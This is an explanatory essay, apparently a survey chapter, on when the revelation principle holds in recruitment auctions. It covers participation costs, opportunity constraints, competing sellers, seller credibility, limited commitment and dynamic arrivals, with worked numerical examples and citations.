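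The recruitment auctions described so far avoid the problem because people who decline get nothing and have no later dealings with the others. In practice, Ann and Ben know each other and can deal privately after the auction. If Ben declines and Ann wins the painting, the price she asks him for it will depend on why she thinks he declined. Recruitment therefore makes it more likely that what a refusal reveals will matter, though Carl can infer less from Ben's absence if he doesn't know whether anyone invited Ben.

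### Staying out may not be an escape

A firm that declines to bid for a patent may still suffer if a competitor buys it. The motivating example in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) is Ukraine after the Soviet collapse. Russia and the United States had no use for the weapons on Ukrainian soil, but they paid Ukraine large sums to give them up.

Suppose two firms would each gain 4 from owning a patent and lose 6 if the other owned it. The seller announces that if only one firm takes part, that firm gets the patent for just under 4. If both take part, she keeps the patent and charges each of them just under 6. A firm that refuses while the other takes part loses 6, so both take part and pay her almost 12 in total.

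Here the seller herself determines $o_i$. She needs a separate rule for each possible refuser, stating who gets the item given the others' reports. The harshest rule gives it to whoever would harm the refuser most. If harms are private information, and $\alpha_j$ is the harm that buyer $j$ would cause by owning the item, a refuser expects to lose

$$E\big[\max_{j \ne i} \alpha_j\big]$$

With two rivals whose harms are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6, this is 4, although a rival's average harm is only 3.

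Jehiel and colleagues still use the revelation principle, and note that one could write the threats into the ordinary outcome rule by adding "nonparticipation" to the possible reports. This works because the seller stays in control after a refusal, whereas the cartel's designer loses control once one firm refuses. In the seller's case, the only assumption that fails is that the outside payoff is fixed in advance. In *Strategic nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) find that some agents do best to stay out even though they can't avoid the harm by doing so. A direct mechanism can accommodate these agents by taking their reports and then acting as if they had stayed out.

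With recruitment, Ann may be able to escape the threat by staying home. Suppose she would lose 6 if Ben got the painting. If only she can invite him, she avoids the loss by staying home, so the seller can't charge her for protection. If Carl knows Ben too, the seller's threat to let Ben have the painting works only if Carl invites him. Ann's payoff from staying out then depends on other people's contacts and invitations, which makes this case more likely to arise than in a sale with a fixed list of bidders. The simulation still works because her absence cuts off the same people in it as in the original game. The standard recruitment model avoids this complication by assuming that buyers don't care who else gets the item.

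### Joining may cost money

Like sending invitations, taking part can be costly. Bidders may have to buy documents, arrange a bond or travel to the sale. In *Optimal Auctions with Simultaneous and Costly Participation*, Celik and Yilankaya study bidders who know their values and pay a fixed cost $c$ to take part.

When participating costs $c$, requiring everyone to report wastes money, because people who would have stayed away must spend $c$ to say so. Celik and Yilankaya therefore let each bidder either send a free message, "No", or spend $c$ to report a value. In the seller's best mechanism of this kind, each bidder joins if their value is above some cutoff, and the item goes to the participant with the highest value. The cutoffs can differ even if the bidders look identical to the seller. Stegeman's *Participation costs and efficient auctions* (1996) proves what its abstract calls a "semirevelation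 principle" for mechanisms with participation costs.

Even with the free message, a static mechanism may not be enough. Celik and Yilankaya assume that bidders decide independently whether to join, and acknowledge that this may restrict the seller. Suppose Ann and Carl each value the painting at either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and taking part costs 1. If they decide simultaneously, the best plan is for each to take part if their value is 10. Someone who wants the painting gets it three quarters of the time, and the total gain averages $7.5 - 1 = 6.5$. If the seller instead approaches Ann first, and Carl only if she declines, the painting sells just as often but the average total cost falls from 1 to 0.75. This raises the total gain to 6.75, which no simultaneous mechanism can match.

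*When Should Sellers Use Auctions?* (Roberts and Sweeting, 2013) finds that a simple sequential procedure can make both buyers and sellers significantly better off than a simultaneous auction when entry is costly and buyers with higher values are more likely to enter. The paper illustrates this with estimates from US timber auctions.

In other cases, people pay to enter before they learn their values. Levin and Smith (1994), in *Equilibrium in Auctions with Entry*, study identical potential bidders who each enter with the same probability, at which entrants expect to break even. The seller therefore bears all the entry costs, and her expected revenue equals the total expected gain from the sale minus what bidders expect to spend on entering.

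To see how this works, suppose a painting is equally likely to be genuine, and worth 24 to any dealer, or a fake worth nothing. A dealer can find out by paying 4 for an inspection, and only dealers who have done so may bid. If two dealers come to a second-price auction, competition leaves them no profit. A dealer who comes alone gets the painting for nothing, which is worth 12 on average. If each enters with probability $q$, they break even when

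$$12(1 - q) = 4$$

so $q = 2/3$. One time in nine nobody comes, and four times in nine both pay for an inspection. The seller earns 5.33 on average. If she asked just one dealer to come and set a price of 16, he would also break even, and she would earn 8.

The usual proof assumes that people know their types at the start, but these dealers have no values to report when they decide whether to enter. The seller can make sure that entering pays on average, but she can't protect an honest dealer from regret, because one who finds a fake has lost 4. A direct mechanism in Myerson's general sense can still cover this case, but the designer first recommends that each dealer inspect or stay at home, and asks for values later. If dealers also privately know their inspection costs, the designer must collect information at the entry stage too, as *Efficient and Optimal Mechanisms with Private Information*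 points out.

Recruitment makes both kinds of cost more likely to matter. Ben may never have seen the painting before Ann mentions it, so he has to pay to find out what it is worth to him. Ann may have to pay to register before she can invite him, even if she doesn't want the painting herself. If everyone has to register, the seller must compensate even those who turn out to know nobody, whereas a free "No" lets them stay away.

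Extra recruits can also make the seller worse off, although an additional bidder normally helps the seller when there are no entry costs. If Ann brings a third dealer to the auction in the example, each dealer enters less often, and the seller's average revenue falls from 5.33 to 4.62. Levin and Smith conclude that sellers may want to limit the number of potential bidders.

### Leaving may have to remain possible

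Individual rationality ensures that nobody wants to leave, but sometimes the law or the nature of the activity requires that people be able to leave. A dating app, for example, can't force two people to meet. Rubbini studies limits on what a designer's mechanism may let people do in *Mechanism Design with Opportunity Constraints*.

Rubbini describes these limits in terms of the outcomes that a person or group can bring about by changing their own moves while everyone else's stay the same. In Bayesian equilibrium, the revelation principle holds if every subset of an allowed set of outcomes is also allowed. In a direct mechanism, people can reach only the outcomes that some type's equilibrium moves would have produced. These are a subset of what they could reach in the original mechanism, so if the original was allowed, the direct version is too.

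Many restrictions meet this condition because they only take options away. For example, a university might require that low-priority students have no influence on the rooms of those above them. The revelation principle still holds, but in Rubbini's model the only efficient allocation comes from students choosing in order of priority.

A rule that some option must always be available can rule out a direct mechanism. Suppose an online collectors' club wants all its members to be linked, but must always let them cut any of their own links. In the direct mechanism, every report leads to the same fully linked network. This gives Ann no way to cut her link to Ben, so the mechanism isn't allowed.

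The club can instead ask each member for a type and a list of people they don't want to be linked to. In equilibrium, everyone leaves the list empty. This requires what Rubbini calls *accountability*, which means that for any set of links a member might cut, the club can attach a consequence that makes cutting them unattractive. If the link to Ben makes Ann worse off by 1, the club could deter her from cutting the link by threatening to take away a catalogue worth 2 to her. A catalogue worth 0.5 wouldn't be enough. If the club can't attach any consequences, the rule works only if no member expects to gain by cutting any set of their links.

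The static mechanism therefore still works with a larger set of reports. Rubbini proves more generally that every implementable rule has a truthful version in which people report from an expanded set of types. However, the designer cannot always remove moves that nobody uses in equilibrium.

Recruitment makes this more likely to matter, because it relies on ties that either side can usually break. An agent's ability to hide contacts causes no trouble by itself if some types really have fewer contacts, because the agent can still hide them in the direct mechanism by reporting one of those types. In the gallery example, every type had contacts, so the designer had to allow for Ann's silence separately.

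### Another seller may want the same buyers

If two sellers compete, a buyer who stays out of one sale can go to the other, and the first seller doesn't control what happens there. The first seller may also want to know what her rival is offering, which is not part of a buyer's type in the usual sense.

Suppose two sellers can each supply any number of identical prints at no cost, and three collectors value a print at 10 each. Each seller charges 10, but promises free prints if at least two collectors tell her that her rival is charging less. No single collector can trigger the promise by lying. If one seller cuts her price to 9, the collectors report it and get free prints from the other seller, so neither undercuts. Sellers who asked only for values couldn't sustain a price of 10. If they split the market, each would earn 15 on average, but either could earn 27 by charging 9.

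*Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) credits McAfee (1993) with showing that buyers may have to report such market information along with their types. This leads to an infinite regress, because the rival's rules may depend on what buyers say about the first seller's rules, and so on. Epstein and Peters (1999) constructed a set of "universal types" rich enough to contain the whole regress, and showed that truthful reports of these types suffice. Peters (2011) nevertheless calls the idea of redefining types this way "right, but unusable".

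Attar and colleagues show that even universal types are incomplete if sellers can tell different buyers different things about the sellers' rules. An auctioneer might reveal her reserve price to one bidder and keep it from the rest. That bidder can become her ally, which may raise the minimum she can count on earning. Sellers can also give buyers pieces of information that mean nothing separately but together reveal a decision. Buyers can then pass the pieces to a rival seller, allowing the two sellers to coordinate.

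Under their new revelation principle, each buyer's report to a seller consists of the buyer's type and the private signals received from the other sellers. With at least two buyers, one round of signals followed by one round of reports can still reproduce any longer exchange, but buyers can't report until the sellers have sent their signals, because the reports include those signals.

Recruitment makes rival designers more likely, because Ann can become one herself. Once she hears about the sale, she can buy the painting and set her own terms for Ben, or tell him about a cheaper one elsewhere. The theorem by Attar and colleagues doesn't cover this, because it assumes that buyers don't communicate with one another, and Ann has to communicate with Ben to invite him.

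## What is lost when the stages are merged into one?

Merging the stages of a mechanism usually leaves the possible outcomes unchanged. But people may find it harder to see that honesty is their best choice, and the seller may get more chances to cheat. Merging also needs care if people infer something from being invited.

### What an invitation tells Ben

The proof for hidden contacts covered dominant strategies, which don't depend on what Ben believes about Ann. His beliefs matter in a Bayesian equilibrium, and an invitation can change them.

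Suppose a painting is equally likely to be genuine or a copy. Ann can tell which it is, but Ben and the seller can't. A genuine one is worth 8 to Ann and 12 to Ben. A copy is worth nothing to Ann. It is worth 4 to Ben if he likes copies and 1 if he doesn't, and only he knows which. The seller offers Ann the painting for 5. If Ann declines, the seller pays her 1 to introduce Ben and offers him the painting for 3.

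Ann buys the painting if it is genuine and introduces Ben if it is a copy. When Ben hears about the sale, he can infer that the painting is a copy, and he buys it only if he likes copies.

In the static version, Ann invites Ben either way, and he reports his taste without knowing whether the painting is genuine. The seller ignores Ben whenever the simulated Ann buys, so his claim to like copies matters only if the painting is a copy, and he would then lose 2 if the claim were false. If the seller instead sold him the painting for 3 whenever he claimed to like copies, he would make that claim even if it were false, because he would gain 9 half the time and lose 2 otherwise.

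The example shows how to extend the earlier proof to Bayesian equilibrium. Suppose the static mechanism has reached Ben, and let $q$ be the probability he gives to the original game having reached him too. Let $G$ be what he gains on average in the original game, once it reaches him, by following his own type's plan instead of some other type's. In the static mechanism, his average gain from telling the truth instead of claiming to be that other type is

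$$q \times G$$

Ben's report can't change $q$, because he has no move in the original game until that game reaches him. $G$ can't be negative, because his plan was his best choice in the original game. Ann has no reason to lie either, since a lie gets her only what she could have had in the original game by following another type's plan.

This argument requires that Ben learn no more from his invitations in the static mechanism than he would have in the original game. Suppose the original game ends in a first-price auction. Only Ann invites Ben, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone else is bidding. Carl is also bidding and knows Ben, but the seller never asks Carl for introductions. In the static version, Carl also sends Ben an invitation, so Ben learns that he has a second rival. He now wants to bid more than the simulation would bid for him, so he exaggerates his value.

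In ordinary mechanism design, the seller can prevent such leaks by telling the agents nothing. *Private disclosures* notes that if a single uninformed principal makes all the decisions that matter, nothing is lost when agents send messages to the principal and receive none. In recruitment, however, Ann has to send Ben a message. The static version is safe if Ben can't tell who invited him, or how many people did. Otherwise, the seller can collect reports first and request only the invitations that the original game would have used, as she did when invitations were costly. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, study the more general question of what can happen in multi-stage games when players may receive extra signals.

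### Sensible behaviour after a surprise

Sequential equilibrium, unlike Bayesian equilibrium, also requires sensible behaviour after surprises, based on beliefs that could have arisen from someone's tiny mistake.

Sugaya and Wolitzky credit Forges with showing in 1986 that, under the weaker concept, the usual simulation works for any multi-stage game, including games with hidden actions.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's counterexample for sequential equilibrium has two players and a mediator who also makes a choice:

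1. Player 1 chooses A, B or C. Choosing C costs her 3.
2. She sees a signal, which is equally likely to be $n$ or $p$. The mediator then chooses A or B.
3. Player 2 learns whether the two choices differ, and decides whether to punish player 1.

Player 1 gains 1 if her choice differs from the mediator's and loses 1 if player 2 punishes her. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing her, unless she chose C and saw $p$, in which case player 2 loses nothing.

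The designer wants the mediator to pick A or B at random, player 1 to match that pick, and player 2 not to punish. Player 1 will obey only if player 2 would punish a mismatch. But player 2 is willing to punish only if he is certain that player 1 chose C and saw $p$.

If the players can only report what they know and receive recommendations, player 2 can't be certain that player 1 saw $p$. The mediator never recommends C, because player 1 wouldn't obey. If she chose C by mistake, she would report whichever signal made punishment less likely. Player 2 therefore learns nothing about whether she saw $p$ from a recommendation to punish, and he assigns a probability of at most one half that she did.

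One extra message solves the problem. With a tiny probability, the mediator gives player 1 a "free pass", a promise to almost always ignore her later reports. She then has no reason to lie about the signal. If the mediator tells player 2 to punish, player 2 can suppose that player 1 got a free pass, chose C by mistake and honestly reported $p$, and that the mediator, in a rare exception, acted on her report. Sugaya and Wolitzky give this chain of events a probability of order $1/k^3$, and a simple mistake by player 1 a probability of order $1/k^4$. As $k$ grows, player 2 becomes certain of the free-pass explanation.

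Sugaya and Wolitzky show that one extra message per player in each period is always enough, and that a designer can find the achievable outcomes without it. These are the outcomes of honest and obedient Nash equilibria in which nobody ever takes a *codominated* action, meaning one that no belief could justify, given what the player knows and assuming that others will avoid such actions in future. Myerson proved the same result in 1986 for his own equilibrium concept. Sugaya and Wolitzky remark that later papers often cite him and then study direct mechanisms, without quite claiming that this loses no generality.

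The free pass works only if players can attribute an unexpected event to a mistake by the mediator. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* assumes that the mediator never makes mistakes, and finds that type reports and recommendations aren't enough in that case either.

The difficulty doesn't arise in ordinary auctions because bidders only make reports and the mediator takes all the actions. Recruitment is slightly different because only Ann can invite Ben. But in the static version an invitation needn't surprise him, since honest people invite everyone they know. If Ann hides him, he sees what he would have seen if she didn't know him. The difficulty could return if the seller also relied on hidden actions, such as Ann's search for contacts.

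### Why more rounds mean more conditions

Although a seller can merge stages freely, splitting a static mechanism into stages may give people new reasons to lie. Take the direct version of the first-price auction, in which the higher of two bidders wins and pays half of her report. Ann's value is 0.8, and Carl's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the seller tells Ann whether Carl's report is above or below 0.5 before she makes her own:

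| | Ann reports 0.5 | Ann reports 0.8 | Ann reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl's report is below 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Carl's report is above 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Ann doesn't know | 0.275 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Honesty is best if she knows nothing about Carl's report, but whatever the seller tells her, she does better by lying.

For any given lie, let $D_k$ be Ann's average gain from honesty after she learns fact $k$, and let $\lambda_k$ be the probability of that fact. The static mechanism only has to satisfy

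$$\sum_k \lambda_k D_k \ \ge\ 0$$

whereas the staged one needs $D_k \ge 0$ for every $k$. The second requirement implies the first, which is why merging is safe, but the first doesn't imply the second. Xiong (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games*, proves that for a class of equilibrium concepts that includes dominant strategies and perfect Bayesian equilibrium, sequential mechanisms can implement only what simultaneous ones can.

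The extra conditions always hold in an ex post equilibrium, where honesty is best whatever the others' types are, provided the others are honest too. $D_k$ is then an average of nonnegative numbers, whatever Ann learns about those types. In a second-price auction, for example, the seller can show Ann every other bid before she bids, and honesty is still best for her.

A dominant strategy may stop being dominant when the stages are split, though. Suppose Ann, who values the painting at 10, bids first in a second-price auction, and Carl sees her bid. He might strangely plan to bid 9 if she bids 10 and nothing if she bids 11. Ann would then gain 1 by bidding honestly and 10 by bidding 11. Honesty is still an ex post equilibrium, because an honest Carl wouldn't follow such a plan. A recruitment auction has the same weakness if Ben can see Ann's bid when he joins.

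### Seeing that honesty is best

An ascending auction, such as the Japanese auction, gives the same result as its static version, the sealed-bid second-price auction. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains why people might still find the ascending auction easier.

Li calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at the first point where it differs from each alternative, the worst that can happen under it is at least as good as the best that can happen under the alternative. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if everyone has such a strategy.

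Suppose the object is worth 10 dollars to a bidder. While the price is below 10 in an ascending auction, quitting gives her nothing, and staying until 10 can't leave her worse off. Once the price is above 10, staying can't give her a profit. In the sealed-bid auction, she might bid 10 and win nothing, or bid 11 and win at a price of 3. Bidding 10 is still dominant, but to see this she has to compare the two bids separately against each set of bids her rivals might make.

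Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who can't make such case-by-case comparisons could still recognise it as dominant. In Li's experiment, people played the dominant strategy significantly more often in the obviously strategy-proof version of each of three pairs of mechanisms, even after five rounds with feedback. *Obviousness around the clock* casts doubt on whether obviousness explains this result. It tests separately the features that distinguish ascending from sealed-bid auctions, and finds no significant effect from letting people bid as the price rises. Almost all of the difference came from the feedback given to bidders, which shouldn't matter according to the theory.

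The usual revelation principle fails for obvious strategy-proofness because a static copy of a mechanism may not keep that property. Xiong offers a replacement in which players reveal their types gradually. At each step, they reveal as much as they can without having a reason to lie, and types they can't yet safely distinguish stay grouped together. A sequential mechanism can implement the rule exactly when this procedure eventually separates all the types. An ascending auction is similar, since bidders reveal at each price only whether their values are higher.

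### An ascending auction with recruits

The recruitment auctions described so far collect sealed reports, but the seller can also recruit during an ascending auction:

1. The price rises, starting with only the seller's own contacts as bidders.
2. Anyone who quits can't return. The seller asks her to invite her contacts, who may join at the current price.
3. When one bidder remains and nobody else wants to join, that bidder buys the painting at the current price.

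Suppose Ann values the painting at 4 and Carl at 2. Carl quits at 2 and Ann buys. She never has to invite Ben, who would have paid more. If Ann instead values it at 1, she quits at 1 and invites Ben and Dora, who value the painting at 10 and 6. Carl quits at 2 and Dora at 6, so Ben buys for 6. The Sybil tax mechanism gives the same results.

This auction is obviously strategy-proof. Ann can't do worse by staying until the price reaches her value than by quitting early, and once she has quit, she gets nothing no matter whom she invites. The seller always earns at least as much as she would from a second-price auction among her own contacts.

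In the static copy, Ann has to decide whether to invite Ben when she makes her bid. Inviting him is still dominant, because the seller ignores Ben unless the simulated Ann quits, but it is no longer obviously dominant. If Ann bids honestly and invites Ben, she may get nothing, while if she hides him, she might win the painting for free. She has to work out that the difference between these outcomes comes from Carl's bid, not from Ben's presence.

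The sequential version gives Ann no positive reason to invite anyone either. Guo and colleagues call a mechanism *degenerated* if, as in this auction, nobody's payoff ever depends on whom they invite. A seller who wants recruiters to gain from inviting people needs a different design.

### A seller who may cheat

In a second-price auction, Ann can't check the bid that sets her price. If she bids 0.9 and Carl bids 0.6, the seller can claim that Carl bid 0.89. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) studies a seller who communicates privately with each bidder and can break the rules as long as no single bidder can tell. It calls a mechanism *credible* if the seller still does best by following the rules.

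When bidders' private values are independent draws from the same distribution, the first-price auction is the only credible static auction that maximises revenue and charges only winners, because the winner's own bid sets the price. Among revenue-maximising auctions in which only winners pay, the ascending auction is the only one that is both credible and strategy-proof. So no such auction can be static, strategy-proof and credible at once.

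The ascending auction is credible because cheating is risky when the seller doesn't know how high Ann will go. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the price starts at the revenue-maximising reserve of 0.5. Carl quits at 0.6, and the seller could sell to Ann at that price. If the seller pretends that Carl is still bidding until the price reaches 0.7, Ann will still be there with probability 3/4, so the seller earns only 0.525 on average. In a sealed-bid auction, the seller has already seen Ann's bid and can overstate Carl's without risking the sale.

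Recruitment gives the seller more ways to cheat. Under the information diffusion mechanism, if Ann invites both Ben and Dora, Ben pays 6, Ann receives 4 and the seller keeps 2. But the seller could tell Ben that someone else bid 9.99, and tell Ann that Carl bid 6, which would reduce Ann's reward to zero. Neither Ben nor Ann could detect the lie alone, and the seller would keep 9.99.

The ascending auction with recruits isn't always credible either. After Carl quits at 2, the seller is supposed to sell to Ann. If the seller instead pretends that Carl is still bidding, Ann quits at 4 and invites Ben and Dora, and the seller earns 6. The seller gives up a certain 2 by doing this, and the painting goes unsold if Ann has nobody to invite, but the seller still gains on average if the chance that Ann knows two people like Ben and Dora is above one third. Akbarpour and Li's result doesn't cover this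 case, because quitting doesn't bring in new bidders in their model. Holding the auction in public prevents the deception, because everyone can see who is still bidding.

Ann's decision stays simple even if the seller cheats in this way, since staying until 4 is still obviously her best plan. Li proves more generally that the obviously strategy-proof rules are exactly those a planner can carry out by promising each agent only things that the agent could catch her breaking. Obvious strategy-proofness ensures that agents want to play their part, but not that the seller wants to follow the rules.

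### A seller who can't promise what comes next

A seller who keeps to the rules of today's sale may still be unable to commit to the rules of next year's. Suppose she rents a painting to Ann for two seasons but can set the rent for only one season at a time. The painting is worth 10 a season to Ann with probability 1/3, and 4 otherwise.

If the seller asks for 4 in the first season, Ann accepts whatever her value, so the seller learns nothing about it. In the second season, asking for 10 would earn only 3.33 on average, so the seller asks for 4 again and Ann accepts again.

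A truthful direct mechanism can't reproduce this if the seller sees the report. When Ann reports 10, the seller will charge 10 in the second season. Claiming a value of 4 would save her 6, so she needs a discount of 6 in the first season to be honest. That makes the first rent −2, so the seller pays Ann to take the painting. If Ann's value were 4, she would then claim 10, take the painting and the money, and refuse to rent in the second season.

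Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, trace the general problem to Laffont and Tirole (1987, 1988) and credit Bester and Strausz (2001) with the first general analysis of it. Doval and Skreta's solution is to keep the report from the seller. The agent truthfully reports her type to a device, which gives the seller only a *belief* (a probability for each possible type). The device's output also determines the current allocation. In the example, it would output "10 with probability 1/3" whatever Ann reports.

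Doval and Skreta prove that such mechanisms can reproduce every equilibrium that a designer with short-term commitment could reach with any other mechanism. The designer's beliefs must be correct, and she must want to carry out the plan in each later period, given her beliefs at that point. So agents still report truthfully and directly, but the mechanism also has to control how much the designer learns.

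Their model has one agent and no recruits. Recruitment may make it harder for the seller to avoid learning too much, because once a recruit has taken part, she knows how to reach him. Suppose the seller sells two identical paintings, a year apart, under the information diffusion mechanism. Ann's value is 4 for each, Carl's is 2, and Ann knows Ben and Dora. If Ann invites Ben and Dora to the first sale, she earns 4, but the seller can invite them directly the next year, and Ann then gets nothing. If Ann hides them during the first sale, she buys the first painting for a gain of 2 and then earns 4 by inviting them to the second sale.

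Honesty is a dominant strategy in each sale on its own, but Ann earns 6 in total if she hides her contacts at first and only 4 if she invites them immediately. The seller could promise to keep treating Ben and Dora as Ann's recruits. If nobody would believe the promise, a trusted platform could hold the addresses and forward only the bids.

### People who arrive and leave

In a static mechanism, the seller collects everyone's report before deciding anything. If some people have to leave before others arrive, she can't wait for all the reports. She can still use a direct mechanism in which each person reports once, on arrival, and she makes each decision using the reports she has so far.

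A person's type then includes when she arrives and when she must leave. Suppose she can pretend to arrive later than she did, but not earlier. Two delays in a row amount to one longer delay, so arrival times satisfy the nested range condition, as hidden contacts do. Kawasaki and colleagues note that research on mechanisms with arrivals over time usually assumes that people can't pretend to arrive earlier than they did. One of their simple mechanisms, which gives items away to whoever comes first, is truthful only under this assumption.

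Departure times are harder to handle, because people can promise to stay and then leave. Suppose a gallery gives a print to everyone who is still there at five o'clock. If it instead gives one to everyone who says at noon that they can stay until five, people who have to leave at three will also say they can stay. As with the driving licence, the direct version can't rely on the report alone, so it has to check at five that they are still there.

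Kawasaki and colleagues' main auction doesn't suit people who leave early. Even the first buyer's price depends on bids from people much further from the seller, so nobody can buy until all the bids are in. Giving items away in order of arrival avoids the wait, but the seller earns nothing. The ascending auction with recruits doesn't need everyone at the start, though each bidder has to stay until she quits or wins.

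Recruitment also lets one person influence when another arrives. In the static model, Ann either hides Ben or lets him bring in everyone he knows. If the sale has a closing time, she can invite Ben in time to bid but too late to invite anyone else. Under VCG, this doesn't help her, because her payoff rises with the highest bid and she can't raise that bid by keeping people out. For other auctions, the designer has to check separately that no one gains from such a delay, because the static definition of incentive compatibility doesn't cover it.
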